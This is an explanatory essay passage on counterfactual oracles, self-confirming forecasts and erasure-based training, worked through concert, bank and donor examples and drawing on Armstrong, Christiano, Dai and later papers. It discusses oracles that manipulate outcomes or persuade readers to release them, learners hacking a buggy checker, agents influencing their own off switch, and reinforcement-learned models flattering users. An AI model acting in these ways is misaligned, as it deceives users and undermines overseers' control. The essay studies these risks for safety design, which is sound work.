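The 60% forecast is close to the 50% chance the concert would have had without a forecast, but the calculation didn't use the 50%. The fixed point is 0.36/(1 − 0.4), and both 0.36 and 0.4 describe what happens when fans read a forecast. If concerts without forecasts sold out only 5% of the time, refitting would still lead to 60%.

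Armstrong made the same point with a perverse donor. The donor has already written a charity a check for £1,000,000 and is willing to give up to £2,000,000, but first asks the charity to predict the gift. The donor then tears up the check and writes a new one for £1 less than the prediction, or for £0 if the prediction was £0. The only accurate prediction is £0, which leaves the charity with nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. These results don't depend on the amount of the original check, and they would be the same if the donor changed the prediction by a penny instead of a pound.

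The concert formula behaves in the same way if fans follow the forecast closely enough. Suppose the chance of a sell-out is *a* + 0.99*p*. The self-confirming forecast is then *a*/0.01, which is 10% if *a* is 0.001 and 90% if *a* is 0.009. A difference of less than one percentage point in how fans respond therefore determines whether the concert is likely to sell out. A self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad in the sense that its accuracy doesn't limit how far it can move the world from where it would have been, or how unpleasant the result can be.

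Given the bank's three fixed points, the refitted forecasts will fall to 10% if the newspaper starts by printing 59%, and climb to 90% if it starts at 61%. A richer model can even produce data that confirm a superstition. Suppose the bank's early records happen to show more runs on Mondays. A system fitted to them might print 90% on Mondays and 10% on other days. Depositors would react, the forecasts would come true, and further data would support the pattern, even though the day of the week does not itself cause runs. Armstrong raised a case of this kind against fitting methods that ignore their own past answers when explaining the data.

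For some reactions to a forecast, no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylized example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one-half. Infections are always low with distancing and always high without it, so any forecast above one-half leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many. A system that refits to the latest outcome would alternate between forecasting 0% and 100% indefinitely.

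This appears to contradict Perdomo (2025), whose *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data. But the two results use different standards of accuracy. Perdomo's is based on *outcome indistinguishability*, which roughly requires that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot tell the predicted outcomes from the real ones. In the pandemic example, a forecaster could alternate between slightly below and slightly above one-half. Infections would be high half the time, so the forecasts would pass any test too coarse to separate 49.9% from 50.1%, even though each forecast would be badly wrong about its own occasion. Perdomo adds that predictions meeting this standard, though always possible, are often undesirable.

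The more worrying cases are forecasts that prompt people to do something they would not otherwise have considered. Armstrong imagined the owner of a profitable company asking an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, the owner may suspect a hidden disaster and close the business, which makes the forecast true. If it predicts ten million, the owner may conclude that only one very risky project could bring in that much, and put all the company's money into it. In the strangest version, the digits of the predicted profit spell out advice to build a superintelligence, which then ensures that the profit is exactly that amount. A search for predictions that come true once people hear them could find this one simply because it meets the requirement, even if the AI has no goal of creating a superintelligence.

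### Why convergence might be harmless

Paul Christiano wasn't persuaded that this is a serious problem. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Christiano agreed that the normal training procedure converges to a fixed point and asked "why is that bad?" Developers gather data while their models are in use, then look for the parameters that would have predicted that data best, not for parameters that would predict accurately if put to use. Christiano wanted to get useful work out of machine learning without introducing powerful optimization that works against people, and a fixed point that nobody optimized for doesn't threaten that goal.

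Christiano also objected to reasoning about oracles from incentives alone, because showing that a behavior earns the highest reward doesn't show that training will produce a model that behaves that way. In the concert example, 80% has the best expected score, but ordinary refitting still leads to 60%.

Treutlein and Hudson partly agree with Christiano. They prefer oracles with stop-gradients to score maximizers because the forecasts match the system's beliefs and the choice among fixed points depends on accidents rather than a goal. But they warn that an oracle might manipulate outcomes while finding a fixed point, and they think the safest oracles are those that predict only things they cannot influence.

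The strange fixed points may also be hard to reach. A profit figure that encodes advice works only if every digit is right, so a system that improves its forecasts by small adjustments can't approach it gradually. Armstrong once found this reassuring but later withdrew the argument. Everyday forecasts already change people's behavior a little, so a system could learn from experience which ones tend to come true and gradually become more manipulative. A sufficiently capable predictor might also work out that an unusual forecast would confirm itself, even if it never came close to making that forecast in training. But Armstrong conceded that most real outcomes are harder to influence than the perverse donor. Donors usually have a budget, and the events that predictions can tip, such as close elections, could often have gone either way anyway.

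*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) provides the most recent mathematical support for the benign view. It studies outcomes that combine a *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the model, with feedback from the model's own predictions. A video's watch time, for example, depends on its quality and on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. When the feedback is linear and its strength is below 1 in absolute value, retraining converges to a fixed point equal to the signal divided by one minus the feedback strength. For the concert, that is again 0.36/(1 − 0.4) = 0.6. Stronger positive feedback would make the forecasts diverge, but Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this.

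If audiences react equally strongly to forecasts, the fixed point in this model preserves the order of the underlying signals. A second concert with half the signal, 0.18, and the same feedback would settle at 30%, half the forecast of the first. Someone comparing the two forecasts would correctly identify the more popular concert, even though both numbers include the effect of the forecasts. But a concert with a weaker signal of 0.30 and a stronger feedback of 0.6 would settle at 75% and overtake the first. Hardt analyzes such uneven feedback and confirms that the fixed point then need not be proportional to the signal.

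Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from two rounds of retraining. The concert forecasts went from 0.5 to 0.56 to 0.584. The second step was 0.4 times as large as the first, so the feedback is 0.4, and the signal is 0.56 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36. The venue can now calculate the fixed point of 60% without waiting for more concerts. It still can't calculate the counterfactual answer, because the signal is the chance of a sell-out after the oracle has announced 0%, and fans who hear that announcement may behave differently from fans who hear nothing. To learn that concerts without a forecast sell out half the time, the venue needs information about such concerts.

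## Predicting the next observation on the assumption of erasure

The venue can get this information by hiding some of its forecasts. In the 2017 design, the hidden rounds determine when the oracle earns a reward. In Armstrong's 2019 version, the oracle makes every prediction on the assumption that its forecast will be hidden.

### A message at the end of the history

A machine in a box receives observations one at a time, *o₀*, *o₁* and so on up to *oₙ₋₁*. It then has to make a prediction, *pₙ*, about the next observation, *oₙ*. (In the 2017 formulas *o* stood for the oracle's answer. Here the answer is *p*.) Sometimes the set-up erases *pₙ* before anyone sees it, and the machine receives a special message, *e*, straight after *oₙ₋₁*. The history contains all the earlier observations and predictions:

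hₙ₋₁ = o₀ p₁ o₁ p₂ … pₙ₋₁ oₙ₋₁,

with an *e* wherever an earlier erasure took place.

In every round, Armstrong requires *pₙ* to be the best prediction of *oₙ* given *hₙ₋₁* followed by *e*, whether or not an erasure happens. People who read the answer therefore get the forecast the predictor would have made if the message *e* had been true.

The random draw can come after the answer, as in Christiano's counterfactual oversight. The predictor always answers a history ending in *e*, a random device then decides whether to hide the answer, and the permanent record keeps the *e* only if the answer was hidden. If *e* instead arrived before the answer, and only in the erased rounds, the predictor could tell which of its answers people would read.

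### Why the definition has no loop

The construction needs one condition. For every history, every possible next observation and any two predictions *pₙ* and *p′ₙ*,

P(oₙ | hₙ₋₁ e pₙ) = P(oₙ | hₙ₋₁ e p′ₙ).

Armstrong's condition means that after an erasure, the next observation has the same probabilities whatever the predictor said. The concert has a 50% chance of selling out whether the hidden forecast was 10% or 90%. The reward version relied on a weaker condition, that the *average* outcome under erasure doesn't depend on the answer. Armstrong's condition covers the whole distribution, which suits a predictor that reports probabilities. It is a factual claim about the box, the software and the people around them, and it fails if information about the hidden answer leaks out.

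Without erasure, a correct forecast has to satisfy

p = P(sell-out | h, p).

The forecast appears on both sides, so finding it means solving an equation. The concert's equation has one solution, 60%, the bank's has three, and the pandemic example has none. On the assumption of erasure, the equation becomes

p = P(sell-out | h, e, p) = P(sell-out | h, e) = 0.5.

The independence condition lets us drop *p* from the right-hand side. That leaves nothing to solve, and there is always exactly one answer.

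The condition also removes the difference between the score maximizer, which forecast 80%, and the system that reached 60% by repeated refitting. Their forecasts differed by a term proportional to *f′*, the readers' sensitivity, which is zero when nobody reads the forecast. If only erased rounds count, both systems therefore forecast 50%. So the forecasts are counterfactual because of the assumed erasure and the independence condition, neither of which involves a reward.

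### A thousand concerts

Suppose the venue puts on 1,000 similar concerts with a forecast of 50% for each, and a random device hides the forecast for one concert in ten.

| | Concerts | Sold out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast hidden | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Forecast read | 900 | 504 | 0.56 |
| All concerts | 1,000 | 554 | 0.554 |

A predictor that follows Armstrong's rule can divide 50 by 100 and answer 0.5. One that ignores the message divides 554 by 1,000 and answers 0.554, which is wrong for both groups. Publishing that number and refitting to the pooled results wouldn't fix the error, because the forecasts would settle at about 58.4%, while 59.4% of the concerts with a published forecast and 50% of the others would sell out. So besides hiding some forecasts, the predictor has to distinguish the rounds with hidden forecasts from the rest.

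A table of counts does this automatically, but many learning methods also use data from similar cases. Suppose a predictor treats the 56% from the read rounds as evidence from 20 extra hidden concerts. With 100 real hidden concerts, 50 of them sold out, its prediction after *e* would be (50 + 11.2)/120, or 0.51. With only ten, five of them sold out, it would be (5 + 11.2)/30, or 0.54. The fewer the erasures, the closer the prediction gets to the rate from the read rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoided this by training their company network only on erased rounds.

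### The price in data

Even a predictor that separates hidden rounds from read ones has few hidden rounds to learn from. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* rounds is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For an estimate of 0.50 from 100 hidden concerts, that is 0.05, so the range within two standard errors is 0.40 to 0.60, which includes the 0.56 from the read rounds. If the venue hid only one forecast in a hundred, it would have ten hidden concerts and a standard error of 0.16. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 2,500 hidden concerts, which means 25,000 concerts in total if one forecast in ten is hidden and 250,000 if one in a hundred is.

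Medical statisticians face the same trade-off. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors can use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If statisticians later refit the score to all patients, it may badly underestimate the danger, since many of the women with high scores took aspirin and stayed well. The paper proposes refitting the score only to a *holdout set*, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score and who get the best treatment available without one.

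Patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, so the set shouldn't be larger than necessary. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the researchers estimated a best size of 10,271, or 2.6%, using synthetic data made to resemble the original study. Another estimation method gave 13,313. If the score's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of patients it learns from, the best size grows only with the square root of the population, so larger populations can hold out a smaller share. An oracle that answered very many similar questions could presumably get by with a low erasure rate too, but one that answered a few unusual questions a year could not.

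Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also warn against using patients who received a score but no treatment as a ready-made holdout set, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. A venue that counted poorly publicized forecasts as erased would make a similar mistake, because concerts that nobody reads about probably sell fewer tickets anyway.

In this setting the counterfactual answer is also the one people need. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. A self-confirming score might settle at 30%. Doctors would then treat the patient less intensively than they would at a score of 50%, and the patient's risk would stay at 30%. Heitzig's objection that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world is weak here, because doctors want to know the untreated risk in order to change it.

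### Erasure without a message

Armstrong also describes a variant for a predictor that has a causal model of the world but receives no erasure message. It chooses the *pₙ* that best fits *oₙ*, conditional on the history, on *pₙ* itself and on erasure happening. Because *pₙ* is now one of the conditions, the model has to infer that an erased answer affects nobody, which was unnecessary with the table of concerts. A causal model has to represent the erasure device, how answers normally reach people and what people do when no answer comes.

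How hard this is depends on what the record contains. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) summarizes computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of questions. Predictions from observation are at the bottom, the effects of interventions are in the middle, and counterfactuals about a particular past episode are at the top. Information from one level is generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Random erasure is valuable because it connects the lower two levels. The share of hidden-forecast concerts that sell out is an observation, but because the device picks those concerts at random, the share also measures the effect of hiding the forecast.

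Despite its name, a counterfactual oracle doesn't reach the top level. It can't determine how likely it is that a concert that sold out after fans read the forecast would also have sold out if they hadn't read it. Suppose that of 100 comparable concerts, 56 would sell out with the forecast and 50 without it. At least 6 concerts must be in both groups, because the groups add up to 106, and at most 50 can be. The probability could therefore be anywhere from 6/56 to 50/56, or 11% to 89%, and data from more concerts of the same kind would not narrow the range.

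If the record contains no erasures, the model has to learn the effect of forecasts another way. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that recorded predictions and outcomes are generally not enough when each prediction was a fixed function of the facts of the case. A venue that always printed 80% for famous bands and 30% for unknown ones could not tell whether the forecast or the band's fame had caused the sales. Randomness in the predictions solves this problem, and rounding can too, under suitable assumptions. If two bands are almost equally popular but one forecast rounds to 50% and the other to 60%, the difference in sales is mostly due to the forecasts. These methods require a record of the predictions, which Armstrong's history includes.

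Such data show how people react to different numbers, but not how they react to a blank page. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle with this problem. Real users always see its answers, and erasures happen only in its planning model, where people always see a blank screen. Nobody goes without an answer, but the learner must predict how people would react to a blank screen from a record that contains no blank screens. The suggested workaround is to use earlier occasions when people got an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. This seems reasonable as long as the learner can recognize which answers were uninformative.

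*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a similar step for predictive models in general, conditioning them on a world in which nobody sees their predictions. But the condition is also evidence about the world. If forecasts mostly go missing when the venue's website is down, "nobody saw the forecast" suggests a website failure, and the predictor will lower its estimate of ticket sales. A random draw gives the predictor no evidence about the concert, provided it treats the draw as random. However, the same work warns that a model given a condition involving a random number generator might infer that a deceptive AI had hacked the generator.

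### Measuring the influence of an answer

Armstrong proposed comparing a predictor's answers with and without *e* to estimate how manipulative an answer could be. For the concerts, the gap is 0.56 − 0.50, or 6 percentage points. If a history without *e* left open whether an erasure was coming, the predictor would give the pooled answer and the gap would be 5.4 points. The gap also depends on the forecast the venue publishes. A forecast of 80% leads to a 68% chance of a sell-out and a gap of 18 points.

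With 100 hidden and 900 published forecasts, the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, nearly as large as the 6-point gap, so a thousand concerts are too few to establish that the forecast affects sales at all. At the same erasure rate, the venue would need about 3,100 concerts for the gap to be twice its standard error.

The gap measures influence of any kind, and more data would not change that. The pre-eclampsia score should produce a gap, because it is supposed to get aspirin to the women who need it. More generally, Heitzig argues that people consult oracles to be informed, and therefore influenced, by the answer. On that view, the concern is an oracle's freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers, and a gap of 6 points doesn't show whether the oracle made such a choice.

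A gap of zero does not rule out manipulation either, because the comparison covers only the observation the oracle is predicting. If a message persuaded its reader to release the oracle but had no effect on ticket sales, the predicted sales would be the same with and without *e*. Effects can also cancel out, as when a forecast attracts some fans and puts off an equal number who dislike crowds. The measure helps identify questions where readers' reactions matter, but someone still has to find out what those reactions are.

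### From predictions to actions

Armstrong extended the idea to AI systems that act. Such a system should often ignore some of the ways in which it can affect the outcome. For example, it shouldn't try to influence whether people press its off switch. Let *b* be the variable on the banned route, such as whether someone presses the switch, and let *â* be a default action. The system then chooses the action *a* that maximizes

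Σ_β P(b = β | aₙ = â, hₙ₋₁) · 𝔼[S(oₙ, a) | b = β, aₙ = a, hₙ₋₁],

where *β* runs over the possible values of *b*, and *S* is a score for the outcome and the action. The expectation is the average score of the action under consideration when *b* has a given value. The probability in front says how much weight that value gets, and it comes from the default action. An action can't gain anything by making a profitable value of *b* more likely, because the weights stay the same whatever the system does. If we replaced *â* with *a*, the formula would give the ordinary expected score.

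*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example of what this prevents. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later works at the bar. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. It also loses 1 for asking to see ID. A human checks 1% of the remaining attendees, corrects any mistake and gives the robot the same penalty. Half of the attendees are adults, and two-thirds of people look like the age group they belong to.

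Someone who looks too young has a one-third chance of being an adult. If the robot gives this person a wristband anyway, the probability that they still have it at the bar is about 0.993, so serving them a drink has an expected score of about 0.99. The robot therefore gives everybody a wristband.

Now let *b* be whether the person has a wristband, and let the default be to ask for ID. Under the default, only adults get wristbands, so the weights are one-third for having one and two-thirds for not having one. Serving the drink is worth

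⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1) = −⅓,

whatever the robot did at the door. For someone who looks old enough, the weights are reversed and the drink is worth +⅓. A wristband no longer makes a sale more profitable, so the robot's only remaining concern at the door is to avoid penalties. The paper proves that under a reward built in this way, the robot gives wristbands and drinks exactly to the people it believes are adults.

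The default doesn't have to be a good way to behave. The default here, asking everyone for ID, would earn the robot an average of −1 per attendee, and the robot never actually does it. But the choice of default still matters, because if it were to refuse everyone a wristband, almost all the weight would fall on "no wristband" and the robot would serve nobody.

The formula also requires every value of *b* that is possible under the default to be possible under every other action, because otherwise the conditional expectation is undefined. Here the human checks make it possible for a minor to have no wristband after the robot has handed one over. But these cases are unusual and consist entirely of minors whom the check caught, so averaging over them would distort a score that depended on age in some other way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) instead uses a causal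 model. It gives the protected variables the distribution they would have had under the default action and otherwise calculates the result as usual, so it doesn't depend on finding rare combinations in the record.

The counterfactual oracle is a special case in which *b* is whether people read the prediction. If the default is an answer that nobody reads, "unread" gets all the weight, and the sum reduces to the expected score of *pₙ* given erasure. A predictor that reports probabilities doesn't need the score, since P(oₙ | hₙ₋₁ e) is already the answer. The robot does need one, because whether it should serve a drink to someone with a one-third chance of being an adult depends on how much worse an illegal sale is than a lost one. The score that Armstrong removed from the oracle is therefore needed again once the system has to choose an action. Armstrong adds that predictions were already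 actions of a particular type, so whether "best prediction" implicitly reintroduces a utility function depends on what counts as having one.

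## What counts as having a utility function

In discussions of oracles, "utility function" can mean a loss that engineers use to fit a model, a rule for picking the answer with the highest expected score, or a preference for some states of the world over others. One system may have all three, but a model fitted with a loss doesn't necessarily pick answers by expected score, and a system that does pick them that way doesn't necessarily prefer some states of the world over others.

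### A loss, a rule and a preference

The concert venue uses only a loss when it refits its forecast after each batch of concerts. Squared error determines which way to move the forecast and how far, and the procedure never compares possible announcements. The forecaster that announced 80% also had a rule for choosing its forecast. It calculated the expected score of every forecast and announced the one with the best score. Neither forecaster assigned any value to a full hall. A promoter's program might, counting a sell-out as 1 and anything else as 0. It would announce 100%, since that forecast raises the chance of a sell-out to 76%, more than any other.

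Squared error alone does not favor full halls. A forecast of 80% followed by a sell-out has a loss of 0.04, and so does a forecast of 20% followed by empty seats. But after an announcement of 80%, the loss is 0.04 if the hall sells out and 0.64 if it stays empty. A system that chooses forecasts by their expected score, and whose forecasts affect sales, therefore does better if the hall fills up after that announcement. The loss, the rule for choosing forecasts and the influence on sales together work like a preference about the world, although nobody gave the system one.

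A preference about the world cannot make an oracle counterfactual by itself. Suppose the promoter's program counts only the concerts whose forecasts stay hidden. Half of those concerts sell out whatever it announces, so it ranks an announcement of 3% equal to one of 50% and has no reason to be accurate. A rule that maximizes the expected score does work, as the 2017 reward design shows, and so does a loss, as the company network of Armstrong and O'Rourke shows. These examples don't establish whether either is necessary.

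### The argument for doing without all three

The argument starts from the definition that an oracle is counterfactual if it reports the probability of each outcome given that its answer is erased. This definition does not mention a goal. Heitzig's objection that such answers describe the wrong world is about whether people should want them, so it does not affect the definition.

The probability must also exist and have a single value, which it does if erasures sometimes happen and a hidden answer has no effect on the outcome. Whether these conditions hold depends on the equipment and the people around it. Designers could get them wrong, but giving the oracle a utility function would not fix that mistake.

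Next, there has to be a way of finding the probability without comparing the effects of different answers. Counting is one way, and exact Bayesian conditioning is another. Suppose the venue initially thinks it equally likely that hidden-forecast concerts sell out 50% of the time or 80% of the time. Of the next four, the first three sell out and the last does not. The probability of that sequence is 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 on the 80% hypothesis and 0.5⁴ = 0.063 on the other. Dividing each by their sum gives 62% and 38%, so the chance that the next hidden-forecast concert sells out is

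0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.69.

This calculation only multiplies, adds and divides probabilities. It has no loss function, and no step determines which answer would be best to give.

Finally, the system has to report the probability it has found. For a table of counts, a programmer can write this step in one line of code. For a large neural network, training has to produce a network that outputs the probability. This is the weakest step in practice. The argument shows that an oracle can be counterfactual without a loss, a rule or a preference, but not that a network trained to predict will have no preferences.

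Exact conditioning usually takes far too much computation for anything larger than this example, so engineers approximate it, which again requires a loss. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require a loss that is zero for the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that exact conditioning on the data would give, and positive for every other predictor. Such a loss measures how far the model is from a target already fixed by the data and the starting assumptions.

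To keep preferences out of the predictor, Bengio and colleagues separately require that the loss, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model not reward or penalize it for the actual or expected consequences of people using its answers. The model can still predict those consequences. It can also predict people who have goals, and its posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one.

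### Four concert forecasters

The concert example can separate the effect of assuming erasure from the effect of the forecaster's method. The four combinations give these forecasts:

| | People read every forecast | Forecast assumes erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the forecast with the best expected score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fits its forecast to past outcomes | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Replacing the score maximizer with a fitted predictor moves the forecast from 0.8 to 0.6, which is still 10 percentage points from the counterfactual answer. Armstrong was right that the utility function can be removed, but removing it does not make the forecast counterfactual.

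People easily confuse the two methods. According to a comment on *Predicting perverse donors*, the post about the donor who changes the check, an oracle would give a self-confirming prediction if it were a naive sequence predictor or "rewarded on results". In the concert example, only the sequence predictor would do this, because an oracle rewarded on results would announce 80%, which does not come true.

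Hiding some forecasts has only a small effect without conditioning on whether a forecast was hidden. If the venue hides one forecast in ten but grades all ten alike, the fitted forecaster settles at about 0.58, as it did with the pooled records, and the score maximizer announces about 0.69. Neither would reach 0.5 unless the venue hid every forecast.

The two systems that answer 0.5 are not equally safe. If the checker had a bug that gave a perfect score to some absurd forecast, a score maximizer with information about the bug would give that forecast, while a table of counts would still divide the number of sell-outs by the number of concerts.

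### Is a loss just a utility function under another name?

Someone could object that every accurate predictor maximizes something. A forecast of 50% has the highest expected score under erasure, so we can always describe the system that makes it as an agent whose utility is minus the squared error. On this view, Armstrong only renamed the utility function.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* contains the best version of this objection. Its diagrams give every system a utility, including an ordinary supervised learner. The paper calls this utility "a kind of fiction", most obviously when all the learning happens before the system is used, since its parameters are then frozen and no more rewards arrive. But the system still acts as if it were optimizing its training reward, so the fiction helps to predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this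 way of explaining behavior the intentional stance. It requires only that the description predicts well, not that anything inside the machine corresponds to the utility.

By that standard, the description fits the refitted concert forecaster only if we also assume that the agent treats the outcome as unaffected by its answer. Without that assumption, an agent that wants a low squared error and knows how fans react would announce 80%, but this forecaster announces 60%. The paper does assume that a supervised learner trained on independent labels keeps acting as if its answer doesn't affect the label, whether or not that is true once people use the learner. But then the fictional utility is the same squared error for the forecaster that announces 60% and the one that announces 80%, so the difference between them comes entirely from the assumption about influence.

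People can therefore call squared error a utility function. Utility functions were worrying in an oracle because they could give it a reason to choose answers for their effects, and renaming squared error does not give the oracle that reason.

### When the answer has to be a single number

A rule for choosing is harder to avoid if users want one number. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of making no profit and a 10% chance of making 100 if the oracle's answer is erased. The mean is 10 and the median is 0. The mean is the better answer under squared error, with an expected error of 900 compared with 1,000 for the median. Under absolute error, the median is better, with an expected error of 10 compared with 18. Both answers are counterfactual, since they describe the world in which nobody read the answer, but the probabilities alone don't determine which one to report.

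The choice can matter far more than this example suggests. Gneiting works out the best forecast for a volatile asset under several common error measures, using the same beliefs each time. If the expected value is *v*, the best forecast is *v* under squared error, 0.455*v* under absolute error, and 2.366*v* under relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast. Under absolute percentage error, which divides the miss by the outcome, it is the smallest positive number the forecaster can name. A forecaster asked for a "best prediction" with no definition of "best" has to choose among these very different answers. Gneiting recommends either announcing the scoring function in advance or asking for a particular feature of the distribution, such as the mean.

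Some features of a probability distribution have no suitable scoring function. Gneiting gives the example of conditional value-at-risk, a measure of financial risk that averages over the worst outcomes. No scoring function for a single reported number makes the true conditional value-at-risk the uniquely best report for every distribution, so designers could not get it from an oracle by scoring that number alone.

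An oracle can avoid both difficulties by reporting the whole distribution. If it answers "0 with probability 0.9, 100 with probability 0.1", it doesn't have to choose between the mean and the median. Users, who know what the forecast is for, can calculate whichever statistic they need, including the risk measure.

This works for a sell-out or a profit, but no oracle could list every possible front page of next month's newspaper with its probability. An oracle could instead draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, as language models commonly do when writing text. Random drawing is also a rule for producing an answer, but it does not search for the one with the best score.

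### Learning from randomly chosen rounds

The idea of withholding a few cases from a system's usual routine and learning from them goes back to Christiano's work on human oversight. The year before the oracle paper, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) listed a recommended $50,000 grant for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight".

*Human in counterfactual loop* gives the example of a system that buys assets, where any simple purchasing rule might sometimes make bad purchases. A person could catch these but couldn't review every decision as fast as the machine makes them. The system therefore consults a person only when a biased coin says to, perhaps once in 100,000 decisions. In every other case it predicts what the person would have said and acts on that. Because consultations are so rare, the person can spend much longer on each one.

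Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* relates this to ordinary supervised learning. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system and then put it to use. This can go wrong if the world changes after training, or if the examples contain a coincidental pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. Christiano proposes to keep training the system while it is in use, on cases drawn at random from those it has already handled.

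Christiano saw this as a formal guarantee that training data and live data can't noticeably differ as long as the system can't predict the draw, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well in use. He thought a less demanding method would be enough for most applications, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick the cases.

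The guarantee is about how often failures occur, so very rare ones can still escape notice. If one live answer in a hundred is bad, a random sample of 500 labelled cases has only a 0.7% chance of containing no bad answers. If one in 100,000 is bad, that chance rises to 99.5%. Yet a single bad answer could persuade someone to release the oracle.

Christiano also noticed that he described the learner as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly", while most other researchers would say that it was trying to solve a problem and that the evaluator supplied helpful data. By his account, this difference in language does not reflect a technical difference between the systems. Only the first description makes it sound as though the system has a utility function.

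In September 2019, Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restated the oracle in these terms. Dai wrote it to prevent confusion among newcomers, since no post explained the idea clearly for machine learning. The restatement has four features:

- **Supervised training.** The system adjusts its answers towards correct labels. For the concert, the label is whether it sold out.
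- **Independent labelling.** The system's answer has no effect on the label. People may see the question, but not the answer.
- **Online learning.** Training never stops, so the system can eventually adapt when audiences change. Dai warned that a system built with the techniques of the time might perform very badly while it was still adapting.
- **Random selection.** An unpredictable draw picks the training rounds, as in Christiano's scheme. Erasure, in Dai's account, just means that the draw has picked the current round.

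Random selection would not be enough without independent labelling. Suppose the venue publishes every forecast but trains on a random tenth of its concerts. The training concerts are a fair sample of all concerts, but fans have read a forecast for each of them, so refitting leads to 60%, as it did when the venue trained on every concert. To get 50%, the venue must also hide the forecasts for the concerts it trains on.

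Hiding the oracle's training answers limits Christiano's guarantee. Training and live rounds still look the same to the oracle when it answers, but their outcomes now differ. The guarantee therefore covers the answers the oracle gives, but not their accuracy once people have read them.

### How much safety comes from supervised learning

Dai first presented supervised training as itself a source of safety. A *reinforcement learner*, which learns from rewards, might find a way to get a high reward without doing its task. Dai argued that a supervised oracle with a secure checker could neither do this nor make self-confirming predictions. After the exchange with Alex Turner about whether any checker is really secure, Dai claimed only that the loss in supervised learning is typically simpler to compute than a reward, and so harder to hack, and that perhaps designers shouldn't depend on this for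 safety. The remaining difference is that supervised learning does not explore.

This is because the two methods receive different information. Suppose the oracle forecasts a 50% chance that the concert sells out, and its grade is minus the squared error. The grade is −0.25 whether or not the concert sells out. That number doesn't show whether the forecast should go up or down, so a learner that receives only the grade has to try other forecasts and compare their grades. A supervised learner receives the outcome itself, so it can move its forecast towards 100% or 0% without trying others.

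A learner can find a flaw in the checker by trying other answers. If a bug records a loss of zero whenever the forecast is exactly 37%, a reinforcement learner that tries every whole percentage will find that 37% gets the best grade and keep giving it, as one of Armstrong's simulated oracles settled on the cheating answer. A supervised learner that starts at 45% will move up towards 50%, away from the bug, because half the concerts with hidden forecasts sell out and its average correction is therefore upward. It could get stuck at 37% if it happened to land exactly there, since a loss of zero brings no further correction, but its training doesn't push it towards that number.

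This protection covers only the training procedure. A trained network could search for answers that bring a low loss, and then it might find the bug by reasoning. Dai concluded that with supervised learning, the search that leads to hacking seemingly has to come from inside the trained model. With reinforcement learning, it can also come from the training procedure.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano likewise said that gradient descent, which trains most neural networks through small corrections, won't optimize for hacking the checker. He thought the remaining danger was a matter of *inner alignment*, or whether a trained model pursues what its training rewarded. Dai pointed out that a model aiming for small real errors and one aiming for small *recorded* errors behave identically as long as nobody hacks the record, so designers can't tell them apart by their behavior in training.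 Even a model aiming for small real errors might reduce them by changing the outcome. Designers would want a model that minimizes its errors while ignoring any influence it has on events, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

Developers usually combine the two kinds of training. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes all the leading language models of its time as reinforcement learners trained with a penalty that grows as their behavior moves away from that of a purely predictive base model. The paper shows that when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, this penalty does not reliably control an advanced reinforcement learner.

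A modest reward can overwhelm the penalty. Suppose the base model gives a flattering answer once in a thousand times and an honest answer otherwise, and flattery earns 1 more unit of reward than honesty. With a penalty of the usual form and a strength of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the system flatters its users about 96% of the time. Someone who wants a counterfactual oracle without a utility function would therefore do better to start from the base model, before reinforcement learning.

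## Self-supervised learning from records instead of erasure

A base language model learns by guessing words in texts that people finished writing before training began. The concert venue could train a predictor in the same way if it had kept records from the years before it published any forecasts. If half of its concerts sold out in those years, the predictor would learn the 50% rate without anyone having to hide a forecast. But it's unclear what the predictor will do at the next concert, when fans will read its answer.

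### Guessing what has already happened

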